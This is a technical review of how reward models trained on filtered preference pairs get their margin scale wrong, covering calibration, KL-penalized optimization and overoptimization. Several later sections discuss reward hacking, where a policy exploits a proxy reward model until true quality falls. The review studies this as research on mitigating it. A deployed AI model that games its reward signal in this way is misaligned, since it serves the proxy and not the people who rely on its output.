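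Thorndike's formula holds exactly for the correlation between the true margins and the differences that judges perceive in the Bradley-Terry model, but nobody can observe that correlation. Margins throughout are in log-odds, so a margin of 1 means that 73% of judges prefer the better response. In this model, each judge perceives the true margin plus logistic noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.81. If the true margins have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.74. Halving the spread of the margins lowers the correlation to 0.48, and the formula with u = 2 restores it to 0.74.

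Multiplying the fitted margins by u to "restore" their range would therefore create the error that the correction is supposed to remove. With u = 2, the scale would be 2 instead of 1.

Dividing scores by their standard deviation causes a related problem because it turns a margin back into something like a correlation. In the half-and-half example, the true margins have a standard deviation of 2.15, so a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.23. In the near-tied half alone, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same margin becomes 1. Preacher and colleagues' advice to report raw slopes also applies here, because margins from differently filtered datasets are comparable only in log-odds.

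A simpler way to make accuracies comparable is to measure them separately for narrow ranges of preference strength, then average them with the same weights. Model 1 in the earlier table is 55% accurate on near-tied pairs and 95% accurate on obvious ones, and these figures determine its accuracy on any mix of the two. The calculation fails only for kinds of pair that the filter has removed completely, because the test set has no votes on them.

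## What have experiments on reward models found?

Developers who test a filter usually train one model on the filtered pairs and another on all the pairs, then compare their accuracy. The results conflict on whether easy or difficult pairs are more useful. They also provide little evidence about a model's scale, because scale does not affect accuracy.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest signed gap

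Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The scores come from two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from before and after preference training. A response scores highly if the later version is much more likely to produce it than the earlier one.

The experiments used ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with 2 billion parameters, trained on four datasets and evaluated by their accuracy on RewardBench. One dataset, SHP, contains human preferences, and the other three have synthetic labels. For comparison, models were also trained on all the pairs, on a random tenth of them, and on a tenth chosen by SDPO, which does roughly the opposite of the method being tested and selects pairs with large margins and low uncertainty.

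| Dataset | Smallest signed gaps (10%) | SDPO (10%) | Random (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

On three of the datasets, training on the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it. But SDPO also beat random selection on all four datasets, which weakens the evidence for small gaps. Selecting small gaps beat SDPO by only 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, and the paper reports a single score for each setting, without showing how much scores vary between training runs.

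The Skywork total hides large changes in opposite directions:

| RewardBench category | Smallest signed gaps (10%) | Random (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Chat-Hard | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| Reasoning | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |

Accuracy on reasoning was 22 points lower than with the full data. Most of that loss came from using less data, since the random tenth did almost as badly and none of the five methods that kept a tenth exceeded 64.2%. The gain on Chat-Hard, a set of more difficult conversational pairs, came from the selection rule, because the random tenth scored lower there than the full data. On RLHFlow, however, the rule seems to have harmed reasoning, with a score of 69.9% compared with 75.6% for the random tenth and 77.2% for all the pairs.

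Further tests on Skywork suggest the rule is fairly robust. Computing the gaps with two other families of models gave totals of 74.9% and 75.0%. The rule tends to select long responses, but taking the longest tenth gave only 73.0%. The share of pairs kept matters more. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the pairs, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, and no larger share did better.

Qi and colleagues justify the rule by the strength of the training signal. In the DPO loss, a pair's signal is proportional to σ(−gap), so among pairs with positive gaps it is strongest when the gap is near zero. It is stronger still when the gap is negative, which means that the selecting model ranks the two responses opposite to the label. They call negative gaps undesirable, but their rule ranks gaps by numerical value, so it selects the most negative ones first.

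The paper does not report how many of the kept labels contradict the selecting model, and it could be all of them. If the selecting model were right every time, the labels that contradict it would train the reward model to prefer the worse response. But the Skywork reward model ranked 88% of Chat pairs correctly, so either few of the kept labels contradicted the selecting model or those that did were usually right. The gain on Chat-Hard would fit the second explanation, because a selecting model is most likely to make mistakes on difficult pairs.

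In neither case do these accuracies show what happened to the margins.

### Opposite results from direct policy training

Most of the evidence in favour of large gaps comes from training a policy (the language model itself) with DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, train a reference model on each half with DPO, and use each model to compute the loss on the half it wasn't trained on. They repeat this three times, average the losses and discard the pairs with the highest loss. Since the loss is −log σ(signed gap), these are the pairs with the lowest signed gaps, the kind that Qi and colleagues keep.

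Selective DPO raised win rates by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline's. For UltraFeedback, the method kept the easiest half of the pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to difficult, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled. They swapped the winner and loser in the most difficult 40% of pairs, and performance did not recover, so they concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. But the test cannot rule out a mixture of correct and wrong labels. If half of those labels were wrong, swapping them all would create as many errors as it removed.

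The filter keeps the half of the comparisons with the lowest loss, which probably widens the reward margins. If the reference models agree with more than half of the labels, that half contains only labels they agree with, so the filter discards minority votes. Gao and colleagues list better reward margins among the method's advantages, but the margins would widen even if the policy were no better.

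*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that DPO worked best on the pairs with the widest rating gaps. It attributes DPO's weaker results on narrow gaps to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely instead of making the chosen one more likely. The paper's method therefore applies DPO only to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5 and trains the policy to imitate the chosen response in the other 7,387 pairs.

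A reward model does not generate text, so it has no likelihoods to displace. Pairs with narrow gaps could therefore harm a policy trained with DPO without harming a reward model trained on them.

### Why the findings conflict

The difference between reward models and policies cannot be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues also tested their selection with DPO. Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest signed gaps beat training on the full dataset on seven of eight measures. On UltraFeedback, its length-corrected win rate was 18.4%, the same as with all the pairs. A random tenth reached 17.5%, and SDPO reached 16.7%.

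The conflict comes partly from different meanings of "difficult". Suppose GPT-4 rates response A three points above response B, but a scoring model strongly prefers B. This pair is one of the easiest in the dataset if difficulty is measured by the rating gap, but one of the most difficult if it is measured by the signed gap (the scoring model's score for A minus its score for B). A filter that keeps pairs with wide rating gaps and a filter that keeps pairs with small signed gaps could therefore both select it.

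The experiments also differ in how much data they kept. Gao and colleagues kept half or more of the pairs, while Qi and colleagues kept only a tenth with SDPO. Removing the hardest half might help and keeping only the easiest tenth might hurt if the most useful pairs lie between those two groups.

The best share of pairs to keep also depends on the model being trained. With Qwen 2.5 models on a small dataset, Gao and colleagues found that it rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. They conclude that small models cannot learn from the most difficult pairs. The 2-billion-parameter reward models that did well on the smallest signed gaps do not fit this pattern, but they learned a different task.

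Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair can benefit one model and harm another. They estimate each pair's influence, which is high if a training step on that pair would also reduce the loss on a validation set. They trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into three equal groups by influence, and continued training on one group at a time. A separate set of 300 pairs showed the effects:

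| Influence of the training pairs | Loss on the test pairs | Average margin on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Medium | Falls steadily | Rises |
| High | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The pairs with medium influence were therefore the most useful. Influence correlated with the signed gap (0.67 for the Llama model), so the high-influence group probably contained many pairs that were already easy for the policy. A filter that combined two approximations to influence that need less compute kept 50 to 64% of the data. Training on the filtered data raised win rates by an average of 13.6% compared with training on all of it.

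With the high-influence pairs, the average margin kept growing while the loss got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the margins grow for a few pairs and shrink for many others. A scale that grows too large would produce the same pattern, so the averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. For example, if 73% of judges prefer A, increasing the fitted margin from 1 to 3 makes the average loss worse, as shown earlier, but raises the average margin in favour of the recorded winner from 0.46 to 1.39.

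### Training length and regularization

When each pair has only one label, the size of the margins depends partly on how long and how fast the model trains. Suppose only the last layer of a reward model is learning, and a pair shares no features with any other pair. Let h be the difference between the two responses' representations, which are the lists of numbers that the last layer receives. Each step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss then increases the pair's margin m by

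learning rate × |h|² × σ(−m).

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so growth slows but never stops. If the margin starts at zero and the steps are small, it satisfies

m + e^m = 1 + (learning rate × |h|² × number of steps).

| Learning rate × squared distance × steps | Margin | Predicted preference for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% |
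| 100 | 4.57 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% |

With plain gradient descent, each tenfold increase in training eventually adds about 2.3 to the margin, regardless of what share of judges would prefer the chosen response. This figure is only illustrative, because real reward models usually train with more elaborate optimizers, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the growth unless a filter has removed them.

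Developers often limit the growth by training for only one pass over the data. During that pass, each label is new to the model, so each step is an unbiased response to how judges vote. On later passes, the model can memorise individual labels. In *CHARM*, for example, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for one pass with a very low learning rate and a small penalty on large weights.

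Stopping training early also affects the scale, and the effect depends on whether obvious pairs were removed. In the earlier model, the score is w times a single feature, and the true w is 1. If w starts at zero and every training pair differs by 0.5 on that feature, w grows slowly. The number of steps needed to bring w to 0.5 would bring it above 0.99 if the pairs differed by 2.4. A label-blind filter that keeps only near-tied pairs can therefore leave the margins half as large as they should be when training stops early, though longer training would correct them.

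A penalty on large weights also shrinks the scale. If the developer adds 0.025w² to the average loss, the fitted w is 0.91 for pairs that differ by 2.4, but only 0.55 for pairs that differ by 0.5. The penalty has more effect on near-tied pairs because they contain less information about the scale. A developer who removes obvious pairs and keeps the old training settings may therefore end up with margins that are too small, provided the judges follow the logistic curve.

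Some forms of regularization do not limit the margin between two responses' scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, trains several of its models with two penalties. One keeps the weights close to their starting values, which limits the margins. The other penalizes the square of the sum of the two responses' scores, which keeps scores centred on zero. This second penalty is zero for scores of 5 and −5, just as it is for scores of 1 and −1.

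Label smoothing changes the scale much more directly, because the developer trains the model as if some of the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues included a version that treats each label as correct with a probability of 0.6. If 73% of judges prefer A, the best-fitting prediction is then 55%, and the margin is 0.19 instead of 1. Even if every judge preferred A, the margin could not exceed 0.41.

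### Gradients grow with representation distance

The formula for margin growth also depends on |h|, the distance between the two representations. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied how this distance affects training. For the last layer, the size of a pair's gradient is exactly

σ(−m) × |h|,

where m is the margin in favour of the chosen response. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound that is also proportional to the distance. When they grouped RewardBench pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradients within each group still increased with distance.

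Two pairs with the same prediction error can therefore have very different effects on the model. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart in representation, so they produce a large gradient. Two pieces of code that differ by one logical error are close together, so they produce a small gradient, even if the error makes one of them useless. In the simplified model above, doubling the distance doubles the gradient and quadruples the growth of the pair's own margin, because that growth is the change in the weights multiplied by the distance.

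Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the four RewardBench categories. This may help explain why every 10% subset of the Skywork data gave poor results on reasoning. If the reward models all trained for the same number of epochs, those trained on a tenth of the data also took a tenth of the steps, which would most hurt performance on the pairs that models learn most slowly. But training on a random 10% of RLHFlow lowered the reasoning score by less than two points, so the composition of the dataset must matter as well.

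Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average of recent distances. They tested this method, NormBT, with two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs:

| Base model and dataset | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
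| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The running average is important because the size of the representations drifts during training. Without it, average accuracy for the first setting fell to 67.8%. Label smoothing also lowered average accuracy, by 2.3 points with Gemma as the base model and 0.9 with Llama. Smoothing does not change the best-fitting order of the responses, so weaker gradients are a plausible cause.

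NormBT gives a comparison the same weight whichever response won. Given enough data and training, it would leave the margins of a sufficiently flexible model unchanged, as a label-blind filter would. In a short training run, it would make the margins of narrow-distance pairs grow faster relative to those of other pairs. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the best of up to 402 responses, but not the margins, so the size of this effect is unknown.

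Pairs that judges find obvious aren't necessarily far apart in representation. For example, a programmer might easily see which of two pieces of code is better even though their representations are very close. Removing obvious pairs would therefore lower the average gradient only to the extent that those pairs also tend to be farther apart in representation.

### Measured calibration of reward models

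The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins, such as 70 to 80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct outcomes. The error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Because the differences are absolute, a model with an error of 0.1 could be overconfident, underconfident, or overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

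*RewardUQ* trained reward models on UltraFeedback and found errors below 0.1 on RewardBench for those with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, but the more confident ones were slightly overconfident. The paper attributes the limited gains from larger models partly to greater overconfidence. The RewardBench errors are probably lower than usual, because the developers rejected any training settings that gave an error above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

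A reward model can also have a calibration error below 0.1 when its scale is badly wrong. Suppose half the test pairs have a true margin of 0.5 and half have one of 3. If the model doubles every margin, its predicted probability that the better response is preferred is 73% instead of 62% for the first half, and 99.8% instead of 95% for the second. The calibration error is only 0.08, although the scale is twice what it should be.

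The benchmark affects whether a reward model looks overconfident or underconfident. RewardBench records one winner for each pair instead of votes from a population of judges. If that winner is always the majority's choice, a model that correctly predicts that 73% of judges prefer one response will be right every time, so it will look underconfident. A model that looks overconfident on RewardBench is therefore likely to be even more overconfident about individual votes.

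*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports much larger errors on RewardBench. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 baseline had an error of 26.7%, and two versions of the paper's own method had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. But the test sorts individual responses into bad, normal and good, so these results do not measure the calibration of Bradley-Terry margins.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in the benchmark has four responses, one of them correct, and the evaluation converts a model's four scores into the probability that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper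 compares the sizes of the models' calibration errors but does not establish whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms and need to be exponentiated first. For scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the printed formula gives the best response a probability of 50%, while exponentiating first gives 81%. Doubling all the scores leaves the first figure at 50% and raises the second to 98%. If Thies and colleagues used the formula as printed, their calibration error would be the same at any scale, so it could not show whether the scale was wrong.

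*CHARM* compares reward models with human votes and does find a direction. Zhu and colleagues took two language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and converted the reward margins into probabilities. They averaged these probabilities to get a predicted win rate, then compared it with the win rate implied by the two models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Their mismatch degree is the difference between the two rates, divided by the human win rate of whichever model people prefer.

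Five reward models all overvalued a preference-trained version of Gemma 2 9B relative to GPT-4o mini. The mismatch was 0.16 for one reward model and between 0.51 and 0.64 for the other four. If the Gemma model's win rate based on human ratings were 40%, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean the reward model predicted 78%.

A wrong scale is unlikely to be the main cause of the error, because its size depended on which models the team compared. With the worst of the five reward models, the mismatch against GPT-4o mini was 0.16 for the ordinary Gemma 2 9B and 0.03 for a small Llama model. The reward model seems to score some features of the overvalued model's answers too highly, such as emoji and bold text. Zhu and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the overvalued model's scores and retraining the reward model on the adjusted rankings, which raised its accuracy on the chat section of another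 benchmark from 68.7% to 73.9%.

A reward model can match the average win rate and still have the wrong scale. A model that predicts a 40% win rate on every prompt has the same average as one that predicts nearly 100% on two-fifths of the prompts and nearly 0% on the rest.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) makes a broader case for trusting the order of scores more than their size. It tested GPT-4.1 nano as a judge scoring one response at a time, not a trained reward model. Across 480 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with reference scores from GPT-5, partly because the judge gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85 out of 1. But when the judge scored two responses differently, GPT-5 agreed on which was better in 73.6% of cases.

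Sood also fitted a logistic curve to these comparisons. The log-odds that GPT-5 preferred a response were about 4.3 times the gap in the judge's scores, so a gap of 0.1 corresponded to a 60% chance. Treating the raw gaps as margins would make the scale more than four times too small. Most of these pairs combined answers to different prompts, unlike the pairs in ordinary preference data.

In a smaller comparison of answers to the same prompts, agreement was 85% on the 26 pairs that the judge did not tie. Eighteen of those pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right. So even a finding that a judge orders responses well can depend on including obvious pairs.

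### The missing experiment

None of these experiments removes obvious or tied pairs from human preference data, trains a reward model on the rest, and measures its margins or calibration on unfiltered comparisons. The closest test of removing ties is the simulation by Liu, Pan and colleagues, in which reward models trained without ties had far too large a loss against known preference probabilities. The closest test of removing obvious pairs is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which tracked margins and loss on unfiltered pairs but trained policies instead of reward models and grouped the data by influence.

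*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares the calibration of reward models trained on actively chosen comparisons with that of models trained on random ones. Of the five methods it covers for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error. The reward models score behaviour in control tasks rather than text, and active selection changes which comparisons people label instead of removing pairs that already have labels.

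## What does a wrong scale do when a policy is optimized?

A wrong scale matters for some ways of using a reward model's scores and is harmless for others.

### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy usually starts as a copy of a reference policy, the model from the previous stage of training. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

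where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats (units based on natural logarithms) and λ is the penalty weight. Du and colleagues give the solution for each prompt:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses, it follows that

log-odds of A over B under the policy = log-odds under the reference + (r(A) − r(B)) / λ.

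The policy depends on the margins divided by λ, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c.

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, λ is 1, and the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, as in the table. With the correct scale, the optimized policy produces A 73% of the time. With a scale three times too large, it produces A 95% of the time, and its divergence from the reference rises from 0.11 to 0.50 nats.

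| Reward model | Policy produces A | Divergence (nats) | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scale of 1/3 | 58% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Scale of 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Scale of 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With the tripled scale, the policy produces the better response more often than with the correct scale. But by the developer's criterion, which penalizes drift, it is worse than the untrained policy. A scale a third of the correct size does much less harm.

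Du and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong reward equals λ times the divergence between the resulting policy and the one the true reward would produce. In the two-response example, a small relative error e in the scale causes a loss of about e²D²p(1 − p) / 2, where D is the true margin and p is the share of judges who prefer A. Without the factor e²/2, this is the formula for how much information one comparison gives about the scale. The loss from a small scale error is therefore largest at margins of about 2.4, where comparisons are also most informative about the scale. Even there, a 10% error causes a loss of only 0.002.

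### Uniform and uneven stretching

Keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree triples every reward margin. Tripling the penalty weight λ undoes this completely. A developer who tries several weights and keeps the policy that people like best may therefore correct the error without noticing it. But if the developer adds the filter and keeps the old weight, the policy will drift too far from the reference policy.

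Some training methods remove a uniform error in scale. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant changes nothing. The division also gives a prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards the same weight as one whose rewards differ greatly.

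Changing the penalty weight λ cannot correct a reward scale that is distorted unevenly. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs on which three annotators split two to one, and trains on all their votes. The reward model then learns a margin of 0.31 where the true margin is 1, and 0.62 where it is 3. On two prompts with these true margins, the correct policy would produce the better response 73% and 95% of the time. Lowering λ until the first figure is right leaves the second at 88%, and lowering it further until the second is right raises the first to 82%.

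The same problem arises when a filter affects subjects differently. If it triples the margins on coding prompts but doesn't change those on poetry prompts, the right penalty weight is 3 for coding and 1 for poetry.

### Uses that ignore the scale and uses that depend on it

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, so changing the margins between scores doesn't affect its choice as long as their order within each prompt stays the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders responses correctly is always optimal for this method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that true quality cannot decline as n grows if the reward model's ranking is right, even if its scores are wrong.

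When several rewards are added together, a wrong scale in one of them can change which response wins. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example with two responses, each compared with a reference response on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on both. The second does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Measured in log-odds, the margins add up to 4.4 for each, so the two responses tie. If a filter doubles the scale of the second reward model, the totals become 6.6 and 9.0, and best-of-n selection would choose the second response, even though each reward model still ranks the responses correctly.

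*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* proposes ensembles as a safeguard, but a plain average over the ensemble has the same weakness, because the model with the largest scale has the most influence. If three models give margins of 1, 1 and −1 for A over B, the average favours A. If the third model's scale is three times too large, its margin becomes −3 and the average favours B.

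Thresholds also depend on the scale. Suppose a developer accepts a response only if it beats a reference by at least 2, a margin at which 88% of judges should prefer the response. With a tripled scale, the rule also accepts responses that only 66% of judges prefer.

| Use of the scores | Multiplying all scores by a constant | Uneven stretching that keeps the order within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
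| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect |
| Reward minus a penalty | Same as changing λ | Changes the policy |
| Ranking policies by average reward over prompts | No effect | Can reverse the ranking |
| Fixed threshold on the margin | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
| Sum or average of several reward models | No effect if all share the constant | Can reverse the order |

Developers can also remove the scale on purpose. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It calls this calibration, although the method does not use observed preference frequencies. Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the ranks unchanged, so a filter that only stretches the margins has no effect. But the ranks also discard correct information about how much better one response is than another.

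### Overoptimization

Optimizing a policy against a learned reward often improves true quality at first and later reduces it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a synthetic experiment, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these pairs. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

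They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization.

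Gao, Schulman and Hilton used no penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a uniform scale error changes how far the policy moves along the curve of gold score against distance, but does not change the curve itself.

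The reinforcement learning curve gives a rough estimate of how a wrong scale affects the policy's gain. If the proxy's scores for the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the solution of the penalized objective lies at a distance d proportional to the scale. If the correct scale would stop the policy exactly at the peak, a scale c times as large gives c(1 − log c) times the peak gain. Halving the scale keeps 85% of the gain, and doubling it keeps 61%. At 2.7 times the correct scale the gain is gone, and at 3 times the policy is worse than at the start. Actual reinforcement learning does not follow the ideal solution closely, so these figures are only illustrative.

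Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) observed a rise and collapse under best-of-n and proposed a method for finding the best n that requires true rewards for a sample of responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other patterns that an imperfect reward can produce, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

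In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) theorize that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or the permitted divergence, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern also held when they sampled noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold ranking.

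If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, discarding nine-tenths of the 300,000 comparisons at random would reduce it by only about 10%. That suggests which pairs a filter removes matters more than how many. The theory does not cover the effect of which pairs are removed, because Aouad and colleagues assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on the quality of the responses, and filters for obvious or near-tied pairs violate that assumption.

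### Bounding the reward

Several methods reduce overoptimization by changing the size of the rewards while keeping their order. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a response from the reference policy and apply the logistic function:

shaped reward = σ(r(y) − r(reference response)).

The result is the reward model's predicted probability that a judge would prefer the new response to a reference response, so it never exceeds 1. The method averages this probability over ten reference responses by default, though one works about as well.

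They compared it with other methods for training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on UltraFeedback. All used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with a second network, the critic, that predicts future rewards. After one pass through the data, a language model judged the policies against their own starting point, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
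|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of predicted preference over a good reference | 47.6% |
| Predicted preference over the reference | 70.8% |

The result most relevant to scale is that rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum raised the win rate from almost zero to 67%, even though at any moment in training this is a linear change that keeps their order. Standardizing, also a linear change, failed. Dividing by the full range makes rewards smaller than dividing by the standard deviation does, which strengthens the penalty relative to the reward and makes the critic's task easier. The experiment does not separate these two possible explanations. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with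 the rescaled reward but held steady with the predicted-preference reward.

Fu and colleagues favour the explanation based on the critic. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the returns the critic has to predict, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their experiments with other algorithms support the explanation better. Shaping helped most with algorithms that use a critic and less with GRPO, which has none. With Qwen3 4B and GRPO, the unshaped reward had a slightly higher win rate than the shaped one, 84% against 81%.

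The log-preference method in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who explain why large margins can be harmful even when they are accurate. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their margins differ by 2.3, so with λ = 1 the policy shifts the odds between them tenfold, even though people would barely notice the improvement. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the predicted preference, the odds shift by only 1%.

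Both shaped rewards depend on the scale. If two responses have true margins of 1 and 2 over the reference, the method of Fu and colleagues gives them shaped rewards of 0.73 and 0.88, a difference of 0.15. Tripling the scale changes the rewards to 0.95 and 0.998, a difference of 0.04. An inflated scale therefore weakens the incentive to improve responses that are already good, although it strengthens that incentive when the reward is unbounded.

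### Reward variance

A scale that is too small can slow training. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spaces the scores of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. If the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c².

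Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale, so that any remaining difference in variance came from uneven spacing between rewards. One model kept the true reward's order but compressed its gaps. Training the policy on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Over the first epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

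This is direct evidence that uneven stretching of the reward scale matters in reinforcement learning even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly. However, the experiment varied the source of the training pairs and did not test filters. Reward models trained on the policy's own responses had a reward variance of 0.63, compared with 0.31 for those trained only on UltraFeedback's responses.

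### A possible path from filtering to overoptimization

Filtering could lead to overoptimization if it distorts the margins and the policy then moves to responses where the distortion is large. The evidence that filtering distorts the margins comes from derivations and simulations, not from experiments on human preference data.

The second step, in which the policy leaves the range of the training pairs, requires little optimization. Suppose true margins in the full dataset have a standard deviation of 2 and the developer drops every pair with a margin above 2. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses is on average 2.5 better than a typical response, which is a wider margin than any in the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect that responses outside the training distribution are the main reason their gold scores fell, but they infer this from the shape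 of the curves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that leading defences against reward hacking struggle on such responses, and that training the reward model on detailed ratings as well as preferences helped.

The margins also have to be wrong in the new range, as they would be if judges treat obvious pairs differently from close ones. Fu and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Their reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.4 over the reference, and became unreliable above that. They had removed pairs with tied ratings before training this model, but they did not train another with the ties included, so the removal may be unrelated to the failure.

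Under the penalized objective, margins that are too large make the policy drift further from its reference for a given penalty weight. Whether this drift lowers true quality depends on whether the reward model also ranks responses in the wrong order.

### The rival explanation: errors in order

If a reward model ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly, the exact solution of the penalized objective never has a lower true reward than the reference policy, whatever the scale. The factor exp(r / λ) is larger for better responses, so it can only move probability towards them, and lowering λ moves more. A wrong scale can still waste divergence from the reference policy and destabilize training.

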